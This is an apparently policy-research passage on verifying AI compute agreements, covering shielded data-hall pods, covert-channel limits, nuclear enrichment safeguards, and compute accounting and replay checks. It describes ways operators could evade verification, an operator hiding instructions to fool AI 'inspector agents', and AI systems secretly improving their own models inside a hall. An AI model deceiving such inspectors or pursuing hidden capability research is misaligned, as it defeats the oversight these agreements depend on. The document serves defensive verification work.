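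The enclosure needs to supply only part of that. If it weakens the signal by 40 dB, the noise needs to be only 22 dB, or roughly 150 times, stronger than the strongest signal the operator could send without a sensor or inspector noticing. But nobody knows how strong that signal could be, and the theorem gives a firm limit only if the verifier's estimates of the signal and the noise are right.

The theorem also explains why poor shielding at low frequencies matters less here than in a SCIF. Slow magnetic signals can pass through metal, but their narrow band limits how fast they can carry data. The experiments that MIRI cites achieved at most 100 bits per second.

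### Five layers

The proposal combines several defenses so that an operator has to defeat all of them on the same channel.

| Layer | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Metal enclosure around a pod | Weakens signals leaving the pod | Openings for air, pipes, cables and doors |
| Filters on power lines | Block fast electrical signals | Slow signals pass along with the power |
| Added noise | Makes a remaining signal harder to read | Fails if the operator can predict the noise |
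| Sensors | Force a cheater to transmit weakly | False alarms and unknown blind spots |
| Inspection | Finds hidden devices and checks the other layers | May miss a device buried inside a component |

Noise could also hide a forbidden signal from the sensors, but the verifier controls the noise and can subtract it from its own readings. MIRI reports that others have used ordinary radios to suppress such noise by 39 dB, a factor of about 8,000. The verifier could also pause the noise at unpredictable moments and listen.

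The enclosure also keeps the noise from disturbing radios outside. An operator might still worry that the verifier's noise generator secretly transmits data from the pod. The operator would need the right to test the generator, which would have to work without a link to the verifier.

### What a few kilobits can carry

As on declared links, a few kilobits per second is far too slow for large transfers. At 5 kbit/s, copying the 70-billion-weight model would take about three and a half years. Two halls training a model with 100 billion weights would need about 320,000 times that rate, even with the newer methods that combine results less often.

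The limit also makes it hard to bring a forbidden model into the hall, especially if the verifier regularly wipes the accelerators' memory. With a weekly wipe, an operator could bring in at most 378 MB through a 5 kbit/s channel before the next wipe erased it. The wipe works only if it reaches every memory device, including any hidden drive.

The limit, like a cap on declared links, does little to stop small secrets from leaking. Even at 1 kbit/s, a 500-word answer of about 700 tokens would take 13 seconds to leave, and someone outside could send in the next question just as quickly. In a day the channel could carry 4.8 million tokens, about as much text as 36 long books.

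At one kilobit per second, a 256-bit encryption key could leak out in a quarter of a second. An operator does not need to smuggle out a key it chose, but a foreign spy who already had an encrypted copy of the weights would need only the key to decrypt them. The kilobit limit therefore protects the operator's secrets less well than it protects the verifier from large-scale cheating. An operator that wanted SCIF-level secrecy would have to add its own defenses.

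The cap that Thiergart and colleagues propose on declared links has a similar problem. They state that it assumes models are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and that companies will need other controls if this is not true. The assumption does not cover a forbidden computation with a short answer.

As with declared links, the limit has to cover total leakage. If each of the reference hall's 75 pods could leak 5 kbit/s and the outer walls stopped none of it, the hall could leak 375 kbit/s. A terabyte of weights would then take about eight months to leak, compared with 50 years at 5 kbit/s. Several kinds of channel could also leak in parallel within one pod. To limit the whole hall to 5 kbit/s, a verifier would have to hold each pod to about 67 bit/s or rely on a second barrier around the hall.

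### A megawatt in a shielded room

Shielded rooms are usually small and contain people or test equipment. NAVFAC's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011), a guide specification for US military construction, covers enclosures of less than 50 m². At 3 m² per rack, an eight-rack pod takes up 24 m² and would fall under that limit, but the whole hall needs 1,800 m².

Heat is a harder problem than size. The pod draws 1.04 MW. An office of 50 m² with 20 people and their computers might produce 10 kW, so the pod gives off about 100 times as much heat in half the space. If the cooling water removes 85% of the pod's heat and warms by 10°C, about 21 liters a second must flow through the enclosure. Air has to carry away the other 156 kW, which takes almost 9 m³ a second if the air warms by 15°C.

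Every opening for that air can also let radio waves and sound through. A metal honeycomb over the opening blocks radio waves, but it also resists airflow, so the fans have to work harder. MIRI notes that some enclosures designed to meet NSA 94-106 reduce radio signals by 100 dB over a wide range of frequencies, but that the airflow, heavy power cables and many optical links needed for AI racks would make this level hard to reach. The proposal therefore relies on a cheaper enclosure with added noise.

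Coolant also has to pass through the wall, and both the pipes and the water can carry sound and electrical signals. MIRI suggests ways to interrupt those signals while the water keeps flowing, but has not tested them at the flow rate a pod needs. Extra equipment in the cooling loop could also leak or fail, which would mean more repairs.

Power cables may be the most difficult. A filter has to carry the full current with little loss and let through the low frequency of the power supply. Commercial TEMPEST filters typically also pass a range of higher frequencies. MIRI calculates that if the signal were as strong as the noise, each of a pod's 64 power cables could carry at least 10 kbit/s in this range. Together they could carry at least 640 kbit/s, more than 100 times the intended limit. According to the same analysis, adding noise to each cable would reduce its rate to tens of bits per second.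 At 20 bits per second each, the 64 cables could still carry 1.3 kbit/s in total. The kilobit limit therefore depends on a noise device that has to work on every high-power cable, and nobody has demonstrated it in a data hall.

Opening a pod's door for repairs removes much of its shielding. With 20 repair visits a day across the reference hall's 75 pods, someone would open each pod about every four days. The verifier could require the operator to turn off the whole pod during each visit. A half-hour shutdown would cost about $450 in lost use of the hardware, which adds up to $3.3 million a year for the hall, not counting the time needed to restart jobs. A weekly repair window would reduce this cost.

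### The cost estimate

MIRI estimates that the materials would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each eight-rack pod. At $4 million per rack, a pod's hardware costs $32 million, so the defenses would add about 0.1% to 0.5%. Materials for the reference hall's 75 pods would cost $2.6 million to $11 million, well below Cankaya's ideal ceiling of $24 million for the whole retrofit.

These figures come from a three-week desk study, and nobody has built a prototype. They assume mass production for worldwide use. Power filters are probably the largest expense and the least certain, because manufacturers mostly make them to order by hand. The low end of the range is the total cost of a filter's main parts, doubled to allow for assembly and testing.

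The range leaves out some large costs, including that of the fiber links for a pod used in training. To keep the operator from hiding signals in the light, the verifier could receive each optical signal at the boundary and resend it with its own laser. MIRI expects this to cost a single-digit percentage of the servers' price for a pod that takes part in the largest training jobs. Even 1% would be $320,000 per pod, more than twice the top of the range.

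The estimate also excludes guards and destructive inspections. Ten guards on duty around the clock require a staff of about 50. At an assumed $100,000 each, they would cost $5 million a year, and within three years their total cost would exceed the high estimate for the hall's shielding. A single inspection that takes apart ten racks could destroy $40 million of equipment. The verifier would save a lot by testing individual servers or cheaper components instead.

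A trial with one pod would answer many open questions. Even at $150,000, the materials would cost less than three accelerators. The first test would need no accelerators, since electric heaters could supply the megawatt of heat while an independent team tried to get data out with its own transmitters. The team should first measure the power cables and the air openings, where the desk study's estimates are least certain.

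## Why nuclear inspectors asked to enter the enrichment halls

A verifier can use gate checks, taps and shielding to learn what crosses the boundary of a data hall, but it may worry most about what happens inside. Nuclear inspectors had the same difficulty in the 1970s at uranium enrichment plants. The machines in the enrichment halls were secret, and the owners wanted inspectors to stay out. After more than two years of talks, six countries accepted that measurements outside the halls were not enough and agreed to let inspectors in for short, tightly controlled visits.

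### A centrifuge plant and its mass balance

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need up to 5%, and weapons need about 90%. A centrifuge plant receives steel cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when heated. The gas passes through thousands of spinning machines, each of which slightly separates the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier isotope. Pipes join the machines into groups called cascades. The enriched product and depleted tails flow into cylinders at stations outside the cascade hall. The cascades normally run in parallel, but if staff connect them in series, the same machines can make weapons-grade uranium.

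No uranium disappears in the process, so the flows have to balance:

*F* = *P* + *T*

*F* × *x*(F) = *P* × *x*(P) + *T* × *x*(T)

Here *F*, *P* and *T* are the masses of uranium in the feed, product and tails, and each *x* is the share of uranium-235 in that stream. *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues for Advanced* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) gives the yearly flows for a plant with a capacity of 3,000 tonnes of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort. The plant turns 5,541 tonnes of uranium into 441 tonnes of product and 5,100 tonnes of tails. The 39.4 tonnes of uranium-235 in the feed equal the 22.1 tonnes in the product plus the 17.3 tonnes in the tails.

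Measurements have errors, and Boyer and colleagues put the resulting uncertainty in this plant's yearly balance at 79 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA wants to detect losses much smaller than a balance with that uncertainty can reliably reveal. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) gives the agency's goals: to detect within a year the diversion of 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium (below 20%), and within a month the diversion of 25 kg in highly enriched uranium (20% or more). The agency calls each of these amounts a significant quantity.

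*Defining the Needs for Non Destructive Assay of UF6* (Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues, 2009) explains that the IAEA sets its diversion alarm at three times the uncertainty to avoid false alarms. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the yearly balance alone would have a 2% chance of revealing a 75 kg loss at the 3,000-tonne plant. The chance would be over 99% at a plant one-sixth the size and 0.4% at a plant three times the size. Inspectors also weigh and sample individual cylinders, which gives them other chances to find a loss.

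### Three ways to cheat

An operator could divert some of its declared uranium. It could also run undeclared feed through the plant's normal process to make extra low-enriched uranium, or rearrange the cascades to make highly enriched uranium.

| What the operator does | What measurements at the boundary show | What access to the hall adds |
|---|---|---|
| Diverts declared uranium | A loss, if it exceeds the measurement error | Little, unless cylinders are stored there |
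| Enriches undeclared feed | Nothing, unless inspectors see every cylinder | Possible sight of unreported cylinders or connections |
| Makes highly enriched uranium | High enrichment, if the material passes a measuring point | New pipes, hidden withdrawal points and traces of the material |

An operator can defeat the material balance by enriching undeclared feed and leaving the extra feed, product and tails out of its records. The declared cylinders still balance, even if inspectors measure every one. A perimeter check could reveal this, but only if it covered every cylinder that entered or left.

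Secret production of highly enriched uranium is hard to detect because the quantities are so small. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, calculate that making one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium takes, under ideal conditions, 0.6 tonnes of uranium already enriched to 5%. The 3,000-tonne plant produces that much 5% uranium in half a day. If the operator took the feed from inside the process and removed the weapons-grade uranium through a hidden pipe, the instruments at the declared stations might show only a small discrepancy.

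Access also has limits. Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981), in *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access at the Portsmouth*, worked through each step of these schemes for a planned American plant. They found that access to the process building would not help inspectors detect the enriching step when an operator makes extra low-enriched uranium, probably because the machines are then running as they normally do.

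### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

*The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), a history based on documents released by the American, British and German governments, reports that disputes over access delayed an agreed inspection method for more than a decade. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from PNNL, a US national laboratory, a former IAEA negotiator recalls that inspectors asked to enter the Dutch plant at Almelo and were refused. He says they could work outside, but from there they could not give any assurance that nobody was diverting uranium or enriching it to a higher level.

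The countries with centrifuge technology had two reasons for keeping inspectors out. An inspector might learn how to build the machines and take that knowledge to another country, helping to spread the technology the inspections were meant to control. Visits could also interrupt production. Gordon and colleagues named both concerns but treated the transfer of technology as the reason to consider less than full access.

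The Hexapartite Safeguards Project began in November 1980. Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* records that it brought together six countries that had centrifuge technology (the United States, Japan, Australia, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands) and two inspectorates, the IAEA and its European counterpart, Euratom. West Germany and Japan disputed the American view that the purpose of inspections included looking for undeclared material and activities.

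The negotiators could choose from many forms of access. In the American contribution, Gordon and colleagues combined instruments, locations and degrees of access into 290 possible arrangements, judged 84 practical and narrowed these to ten example strategies. They warned that nobody had yet established whether any of the ten would work.

Inspectors could install and service the radiation monitors fixed in the hall themselves, which was the most intrusive option for that equipment. They could also install the monitors and leave maintenance to plant staff, who would swap sealed modules while inspectors checked the signals remotely. A third option was for plant staff to do the installation too. Inspectors could carry portable instruments through the hall, or wait outside while plant staff carried sealed ones. If plant staff carried them, inspectors needed proof of where the instrument was and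 that staff were using it correctly, and Gordon and colleagues doubted that this was practicable. A verifier would face the same problem if an operator's technicians carried a sealed test device around a data hall.

Their comparison also gives a strong technical reason to go inside. Of the measures they selected, only looking at the equipment could confirm that its layout matched the declared design. Radiation monitors could detect highly enriched uranium, but not whether somebody had prepared the plant to make it.

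Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands ran a joint enrichment program and tried to negotiate as one. Walker found that they had great difficulty agreeing on a position in the first year. By late 1981 the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectorates on the inspection rules for Almelo. Walker accepts that the three-way partnership slowed the work, but he thinks its value against proliferation and the access eventually agreed together outweighed the benefit of a quicker Dutch deal.

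The project ended on February 4, 1983. Its participants chose limited-frequency unannounced access, under which inspectors would occasionally visit the cascade halls at very short notice but do most of their measuring outside the halls. *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards at centrifuge enrichment* adds that the same approach was to apply to every country with the technology, so no operator would have to reveal more than its competitors.

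The participants had also debated monitoring the edge of the cascade area as a closed boundary, but decided that the visits made this unnecessary, according to *Radiation-Triggered Surveillance for UF6 Monitoring* (Curtis, 2015). The Belfer Center, a Harvard research institute, says in its notice of a talk by Walker that political compromise largely settled the question of cascade access. The negotiators were therefore not choosing between perimeter monitoring and inspection purely on technical merit.

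### What happens on a visit

The operator must give inspectors access to the cascades within two hours of their request. Laughter, McCowan and colleagues (2012) write in *Implementing Safeguards-by-Design at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* that two hours is enough time to cover sensitive equipment and find escorts, but should be too short to remove a large amount of illicit piping and clean up afterward.

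Plant staff accompany the inspectors along a fixed route, which must pass the relevant pipes while keeping the most sensitive parts of the machines out of view. Inspectors look for undeclared places to feed or withdraw gas, changes to the piping, and extra pipes leaving the area. They compare what they see with photographs taken when the plant was built. The photographs stay on site, so inspectors don't take home a record of the design.

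Inspectors also wipe surfaces to collect dust, which a laboratory can examine for particles of highly enriched uranium. They take many samples at the start to learn what is normal for the plant, then more at random. The host country can receive duplicates so that its own laboratory could check a disputed result.

A radiation detector placed against a product pipe can show whether the gas inside is enriched to less than 20%. Inspectors don't need to learn the exact enrichment, but they must be able to follow the pipe by eye back to the cascade, because a reading from the wrong pipe would be useless. The measurement is difficult because the gas is at very low pressure and deposits of uranium inside the pipe produce their own signal.

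Operators can hide other secrets with curtains, covers and displays that staff can switch off from a central room while the instruments keep recording. For instruments that report to Vienna, Boyer and colleagues suggested in 2010 that an operator could ask to send only a colored status signal each day and the full data less often. But they noted that a green light does not give inspectors the data they need to confirm that the instruments worked properly.

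### Undeclared feed and the instruments added later

The 1983 approach covered the diversion of declared uranium and the production of highly enriched uranium, but Boyer and colleagues point out in both papers that it did not address undeclared feed. Curtis reports that the negotiators had considered the problem but judged that bookkeeping outside the halls and visits inside would deter its use at plants with a capacity below 2,000 tonnes of separative work a year. Some newer plants have a far larger capacity.

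The IAEA's first remedy was to make the operator commit to its records before inspectors arrived. The operator records each cylinder movement in an electronic "mailbox" that timestamps the entry and prevents later changes. Inspectors then arrive at short notice and compare the cylinders they find with the entries. An operator with a cylinder to hide must either declare it, which gives up the secrecy, or leave it out and risk an inspection while it is still there. Hashing the traffic on a data link relies on the same kind of commitment. Boyer and colleagues report that a trial at the Gronau plant in Germany showed the mailbox method was workable, but they do not say how often it would catch a determined cheat.

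Inspectors can also compare the enrichment work implied by the declared cylinders with the plant's capacity. The work is

*W* = *P* × *V*(*x*(P)) + *T* × *V*(*x*(T)) − *F* × *V*(*x*(F)),

where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). For the flows given above, *W* comes to about 2,960 tonnes, close to the plant's nominal 3,000. If the declared cylinders accounted for only 2,500 tonnes, the operator would have to show that some of its machines had been idle. The missing 500 tonnes could otherwise have produced 49 significant quantities of low-enriched uranium in a year.

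Unannounced visits can also miss short violations. If inspectors make 12 visits a year on random days, they have a 64% chance of visiting at least once during a violation that lasts 30 days, but only a 9% chance if it lasts three days. Boyer and colleagues concluded in 2010 that visits could detect the production of highly enriched uranium only where making one significant quantity takes about 20 to 30 days, which is likely only at small plants.

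Goldston and colleagues modeled how fast a larger plant could make highly enriched uranium. Their example plant has eight units of ten cascades each, with a total capacity of 4,000 tonnes. An operator that rearranged one unit could use nine of its cascades to enrich uranium from 5% to 34% and the tenth to enrich that to 94%. With ten days of stored product and steady supplies from the other seven units, it could make 17 significant quantities a month. Even a plant with a single unit could make 1.7 in three days from a month's stock. The operator would also need time to change the pipes and let the gas flow settle. Goldston and colleagues describe their scenarios as only a guide.

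Instruments that run continuously could shorten the time between a violation and its discovery. One of these, the online enrichment monitor, combines a gamma-ray detector fixed to a pipe with temperature and pressure sensors. The detector measures how much uranium-235 is in the gas, the sensors give the total amount of gas, and the ratio of the two is the enrichment. Goldston and colleagues reported in 2016 that the IAEA was starting to use these monitors.

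Load cells, the scales under the cylinders at the feed and withdrawal stations, measure how fast the cylinders empty and fill. Combined with the enrichment readings, these measurements could show the balance of each unit almost in real time. Cleary, Carchon and van der Meer simulated a similar system in *Safeguard Analysis of Material Flows in a Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant*. In the simulation, it detected both diversion schemes they tried, but they had no experimental results. The load cells also belong to the operator, so Goldston and colleagues do not regard them as an independent source.

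An operator could get around all these instruments by declaring a unit offline for maintenance, because inspectors would then expect to see an empty pipe. Goldston and colleagues suggest sealing the ports that an operator could use to reconnect cascades, and watching for hydrogen fluoride, a gas that forms when leaking uranium hexafluoride meets moist air. The operator of a data hall might similarly declare a pod under repair, so the verifier would want evidence that it was switched off.

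Cameras can count cylinders at the stations. The IAEA said in 2015 that it was using seals and surveillance in this area at Iran's Natanz plant, and Curtis reports more limited use at Resende in Brazil. But most IAEA cameras are triggered by motion, which produces thousands of files a month in a busy area. Curtis proposes triggering them with radiation detectors so that they record only when a uranium cylinder passes. He found no evidence that anyone had tried this at a centrifuge plant. These cameras still could not measure how much uranium a cylinder held.

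The problem remains unsolved after four decades of added safeguards. In *Can Commercial-Scale Uranium Enrichment Plants be Safeguarded?* (2025), Goldston calls it "very difficult" to verify that enrichment is exclusively peaceful, but thinks verification may become possible with modified versions of the restrictions and inspections in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran.

### What carries over to a data hall

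Comparing an enrichment hall with a data hall is useful mainly for showing how they differ. Uranium is conserved, so measurements at the boundary of an enrichment hall reveal something about the process inside. A data hall's electricity and heat also balance, but they balance in the same way whether the workload is permitted or forbidden. Nor is there a fixed ratio between a computation's input data and its output data.

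Chip-hours are the nearest equivalent of separative work, since both measure how much of a plant's capacity the operator has used. Inspectors can calculate separative work from the contents of the cylinders. But if an operator claims that it used a million chip-hours to serve customers, inspectors can't confirm this from the size of the answers.

Physical traces are just as important. Rearranging cascades means cutting into pipes or connecting new ones, and may release gas that a sensor can detect. Highly enriched uranium may leave particles that inspectors can later collect with a wipe. By contrast, an operator can use software to switch accelerators from one job to another in minutes, without moving a cable. An inspector walking through the reference hall two hours later would see the same racks, whatever they had been running.

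Unannounced visits would still help inspectors find undeclared hardware. If inspectors arrived on two hours' notice, an operator with 30 undeclared racks would have to remove one every four minutes to hide them all. But the operator could unplug an undeclared cable in seconds, so inspectors would need cameras and seals between visits as well. The nuclear methods for protecting secrets, such as fixed routes, covered equipment, photographs that stay on site and pass-or-fail readings, should also work well in data halls.

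The agreement would also need to state the facility size for which the parties judged it adequate. The 1983 approach relied on a judgment about plants below 2,000 tonnes, and the industry outgrew it. AI hardware changes much faster than centrifuge plants, so a similar judgment about data halls could be out of date within a few years.

At the missile plant in Votkinsk, inspectors could stay outside because they were looking for one large object that had to leave by the gate. An enrichment plant is more adaptable, and the countries with centrifuge technology accepted that measuring its flows could not fully establish what its machines were set up to do. A data hall is even more adaptable. Inspectors at a well-guarded perimeter can verify flows of equipment and, within limits, of data. To check the workload as well, they need some access to records of the computation inside, such as tapped traffic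 between pods that can be replayed in a jointly controlled room.

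## Why a sealed hall can still run a forbidden computation

A verifier could carry out every measure described so far perfectly and still not know whether the operator kept the rules. Suppose that for 90 days nobody opens a door at the reference hall, every seal stays intact, and data crosses the boundary only on declared links. The verifier can then be confident that the same 43,200 accelerators were there throughout, but it has learned very little about what they computed.

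### What the hall can do in 90 days

If each accelerator performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the hall's total over 90 days is

43,200 × 10¹⁵ × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

A speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip is a reasonable round figure for the reference hall. Baker and colleagues use a peak of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ for Nvidia's H100 accelerator and say that developers commonly achieve about 50% of that in training, or 0.99 × 10¹⁵. The peak is for 8-bit numbers, and an H100 is about half as fast with the 16-bit numbers that many developers train with, but racks of 72 hold newer and faster chips than the H100.

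Some governments have used the number of operations in a training run as a rough measure of risk. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵, which the hall would reach in less than three days. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a threshold of 10²⁶, which would take about 27 days. Meta's Llama 3 paper reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for its largest model, which would take the hall ten days. Developers have disclosed few such figures since, and the newest models probably used many more operations. A run ten times the size of Llama 3's would take the hall 102 days.

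These comparisons may understate the problem. Scher and Thiergart describe the size of a training run as only a proxy for its danger, and they expect better algorithms to make dangerous runs possible with less and less computation.

### The argument and the objections to it

The argument that sealing does not constrain computation has four premises:

1. Accelerators can run almost any AI workload.
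2. A permitted and a forbidden workload can use the same hardware, power and external traffic.
3. Everything the forbidden workload needs can already be inside the hall.
4. The operator can use the result inside the hall or send it out in small, permitted outputs.

If all four are true, an intact perimeter does not show that the operator kept the rules.

Accelerators are general-purpose because training, inference and many scientific simulations rely on the same basic arithmetic. Manufacturers could instead make chips that are good at inference and very inefficient at training. Scher and Thiergart hope for such chips, though they note that not all of today's inference chips are limited enough. Baker and colleagues discuss chips that would refuse to run forbidden workloads. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, and report that individual researchers on small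 budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Even if the new chips worked, the chips would constrain the computation, and the sealed hall would only help protect them.

Permitted and forbidden workloads can look alike, even though training and inference often differ in their power use and internal traffic, because many rules would not separate training from inference. Cankaya gives examples such as a ban on deploying a model before approval, or on using AI for fraud or covert influence campaigns. An approved model could write an advertisement for a shop and then a post for an influence campaign using the same chips, the same power and the same number of bytes. Cankaya therefore expects that a verifier would learn little about compliance from a model's total training operations or the share of computing spent on training. He wants evidence that identifies every forward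 pass, meaning each time data runs through the model.

The models and data that a sealed hall needs for approved work can also be used for a forbidden computation. Checking the hall's storage before sealing it and inspecting every later delivery could keep forbidden inputs out of an empty hall, but may not be enough for a working one. Fifteen trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3, take up 34 TB at 18 bits each and fit on a few drives. An approved model is also a good starting point for training a forbidden one, and it can write new training data. The only forbidden input may be a small change to the training code.

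A forbidden model that never leaves the hall can still be useful if the hall has a link to the outside. If the hall serves customers, the operator can run the model behind the same link, and its answers will look like any others. Any practical cap on outgoing data would let a one-page answer through. The operator could also store the finished model until the agreement collapses, and then start with an advantage over its rival.

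The perimeter still limits how much computing the hall can do. If an agreement banned training runs above 10²⁷ operations, an isolated hall would need at least 268 days to break it. Counting the chips and strictly limiting links to other halls may be enough to enforce a rule like this.

### Four rules, from easy to hard

The easiest rule to verify is that the accelerators must stay switched off. The second premise fails in this case, because any computation would draw power that switched-off accelerators don't. The operator would open the circuit breakers that feed the racks, and the verifier would seal them and put a meter on the supply. A single running rack would draw 130 kW, which is easy to notice on a meter that should read zero.

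Lights and cameras still need electricity. If they shared a meter with the racks and had an allowance of 100 kW, the operator could divert enough power to run at most about 55 accelerators. In 90 days these could perform 4.3 × 10²³ operations, or about 1% of the computation used to train Llama 3. A separate meter for the racks would let the verifier detect even this diversion. The verifier would also have to disconnect the backup batteries, since a battery that can power the whole hall for five minutes could run one rack for 50 hours. Inspectors would have to rule out undeclared cables and generators too.

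Seals and meters are enough for a rule that a hall must stay idle, but the rule is expensive. An idle hall's equipment loses about $1.6 million in value a day. Scher and Thiergart see shutdowns as a measure for emergencies or transitions, because AI systems may be doing valuable or critical work. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar pause in extreme cases, while the verifier investigates a suspected violation. The pause would show that no violation was continuing in the declared halls, but not whether one had already happened.

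A rule that allows only inference is harder to verify. Limiting the bandwidth between small groups of accelerators can prevent them from training a large model together, but each group can still train alone. In 90 days, one of the hall's 576-accelerator pods could perform 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about 12% of Llama 3's total. A group of 128, the size Scher and Thiergart use as an example, could perform about 10²⁴ in that time. They warn that the limits might allow inference on text but not on images or video. Inference can also be part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training software uses the results to adjust the weights. An inference hall could produce those attempts for a forbidden training run elsewhere.

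Suppose the hall is allowed to train only one declared model. If the declared run used 97% of the available chip-hours, in 90 days the other 3% would still be enough to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The operator could also train the declared model on forbidden data. That would not change the number of chip-hours and might not noticeably change the power use.

The hardest case is AI systems doing research whose results never leave the hall. An agreement might allow AI systems to write and repair software but ban them from developing more capable models. Inside the hall, they could still invent training methods, test them on small models and then improve the model they run on. A verifier at the perimeter would see only the usual electricity and heat.

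Even full records might not show whether a computation was forbidden, because the same code can serve a permitted or a forbidden purpose. Cankaya suggests AI "inspector agents" could read samples of the records in the jointly controlled room. One protocol he cites lets the inspector answer only true, false, unsure or error, which limits how much it can reveal. An operator might try to fool the inspector with instructions hidden in the text it reads, and Cankaya lists resistance to such tricks as an open problem.

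### What a sealed hall adds to other methods

Most ways to narrow this gap work better inside a sealed hall, though they are not themselves forms of facility containment. The hall helps mainly by protecting the measuring devices. Cankaya thinks that nobody will soon be able to guarantee that a device is free from tampering without physically guarding it.

| Method | What it can show | Is it facility containment? | What the sealed hall contributes |
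|---|---|---|---|
| Power and other sensors | How active the chips are, and sometimes the type of workload | Partly | Protected sensors and no hidden power supply |
| Re-running sampled work | Whether a declared computation is genuine | No | Protected network taps and a guarded room for the checks |
| Memory wipes | Whether hidden data could have survived | Partly | A known amount of memory and a way to cut the links |
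| Boundaries around pods | How large a training run could be | Yes, on a smaller scale | An outer barrier around the devices that limit traffic |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff know about hidden work | No | A record of who entered |

### Power readings and compute accounting

A verifier could try to identify a workload from its power use. Cankaya cites a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which an AI inspector used readings of power, chip utilization, memory, clock speed and temperature to distinguish training from inference and classify the model's size. The demonstration did not include an operator trying to deceive the inspector, so it is weak evidence that the method would catch one. Scher and Thiergart think many such methods would be easy to fool, for example by making training 20% slower so that it looks like inference. A 90-day run would then take about 112 days, a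 delay that a government might gladly accept.

One proposed remedy is to let an inspector temporarily see the code, confirm that the chips are running approved inference and record their power use. Later power readings have to stay close to this baseline. The method suits a hall that runs the same model for months. An operator that often changes its software or models would need a new inspection each time and have to show its code again.

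Baker and colleagues consider the division into training and inference too coarse to verify most rules on its own. They put more weight on compute accounting, in which the operator has to explain nearly all of the hall's chip-hours. One version of the calculation is

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization),

where utilization is the share of the peak speed that the chips actually achieve. The reference hall has 93.3 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the peak is 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and the verifier assumes 50% utilization, an operator that declares 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations has explained all of them.

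The weak point is the assumed utilization. If the operator secretly reaches 60%, it can finish the declared work in 77.8 million chip-hours and use the remaining 15.6 million for another 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly twice Llama 3's total. The verifier could assume 60%, but then an honest operator that achieved only 50% could not account for a sixth of its chip-hours. According to Baker and colleagues, utilization can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software. They suggest helping honest operators become more efficient and treating an unexpected power pattern as a sign that an operator has found a faster method.

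The verifier could instead estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips use. But the energy per operation depends on the precision of the numbers, how far the data travels inside the machine, and the chip's temperature and age. Baker and colleagues note that Meta's training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Even 1% of the reference hall's 90-day total is 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Baker and colleagues conclude that measurements from outside the chip are best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

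An operator could also pad its records with work it never did. It might declare the same job twice, or submit code with useless steps and skip them when running it. The verifier therefore needs to check that the operator actually did the work it declared.

### Re-running sampled work

The replay that checks a hall's answers can also check a training run. The verifier picks a random pair of consecutive checkpoints. Computers in the jointly controlled room start from the earlier one, repeat the declared training and compare the result with the later one.

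Reproducing a result does not prove that the operator did the work as declared. Baker and colleagues describe an attack in which the supposed training code copies finished weights that the operator has hidden in the data. In another attack, the operator joins pieces of different training runs and presents them as one. The joins are rare, so a random sample would probably miss them, and the verifier would have to check every segment with tests that take little compute.

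The main defenses come from research by Choi and colleagues that Baker and colleagues discuss. The initial weights and the order of the data must be verifiably random, so that the operator cannot choose them to produce a desired result. The verifier also tests whether each checkpoint has memorized the most recent data especially well, as a genuine one should. These defenses have had only limited testing. A random data order is also impossible when a model generates its own data during training, as it often does in reinforcement learning.

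An attacker can also take advantage of small rounding differences, because the verifier has to decide how large a mismatch to accept. *OVIG* (2026) warns that many checks reduce a stretch of training to a single distance between two results, and that an attacker can exploit a generous margin, especially over long stretches. It proposes comparing gradients, the adjustments that training makes to the weights, and basing the margin on the differences that hardware produces in honest runs.

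The verifier may have to repeat the work on chips it does not trust. Cankaya's solution is to give such a chip the inputs but withhold the operator's claimed answer, so that a sabotaged chip cannot copy it. A small, simple device that the verifier does trust then compares the two answers.

A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs, so it could remove the need for the verifier's computers to handle secret data. Cankaya reports that one system needed 803 seconds on a single accelerator to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 300 checks would take about 67 hours, which is already practical for small samples. However, the most capable models are much larger.

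All of these checks start from what the operator declares, so they cannot find work that the operator leaves out. Cankaya and colleagues place undeclared computing resources outside the scope of their gateway. Re-running and accounting therefore depend on each other, since re-running shows that the declared work is genuine and accounting shows how little room is left for anything else. The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that RAND, using a game-theoretic model, recommends adding methods that do not depend on computing, such as checking who the customers are.

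### Exact replay of inference

A verifier would not need a margin for rounding differences if it could reproduce a computation exactly. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that this is already possible for most inference. Rounding differences arise when a chip adds numbers in a different order. That order depends on things the operator can record, such as the type of chip, the software version and the batch size (the number of requests the chip handles together). When Cankaya kept these the same, unmodified software gave identical results, except in the software for some models with compressed weights, where parallel processes add to the same number in an unpredictable order.

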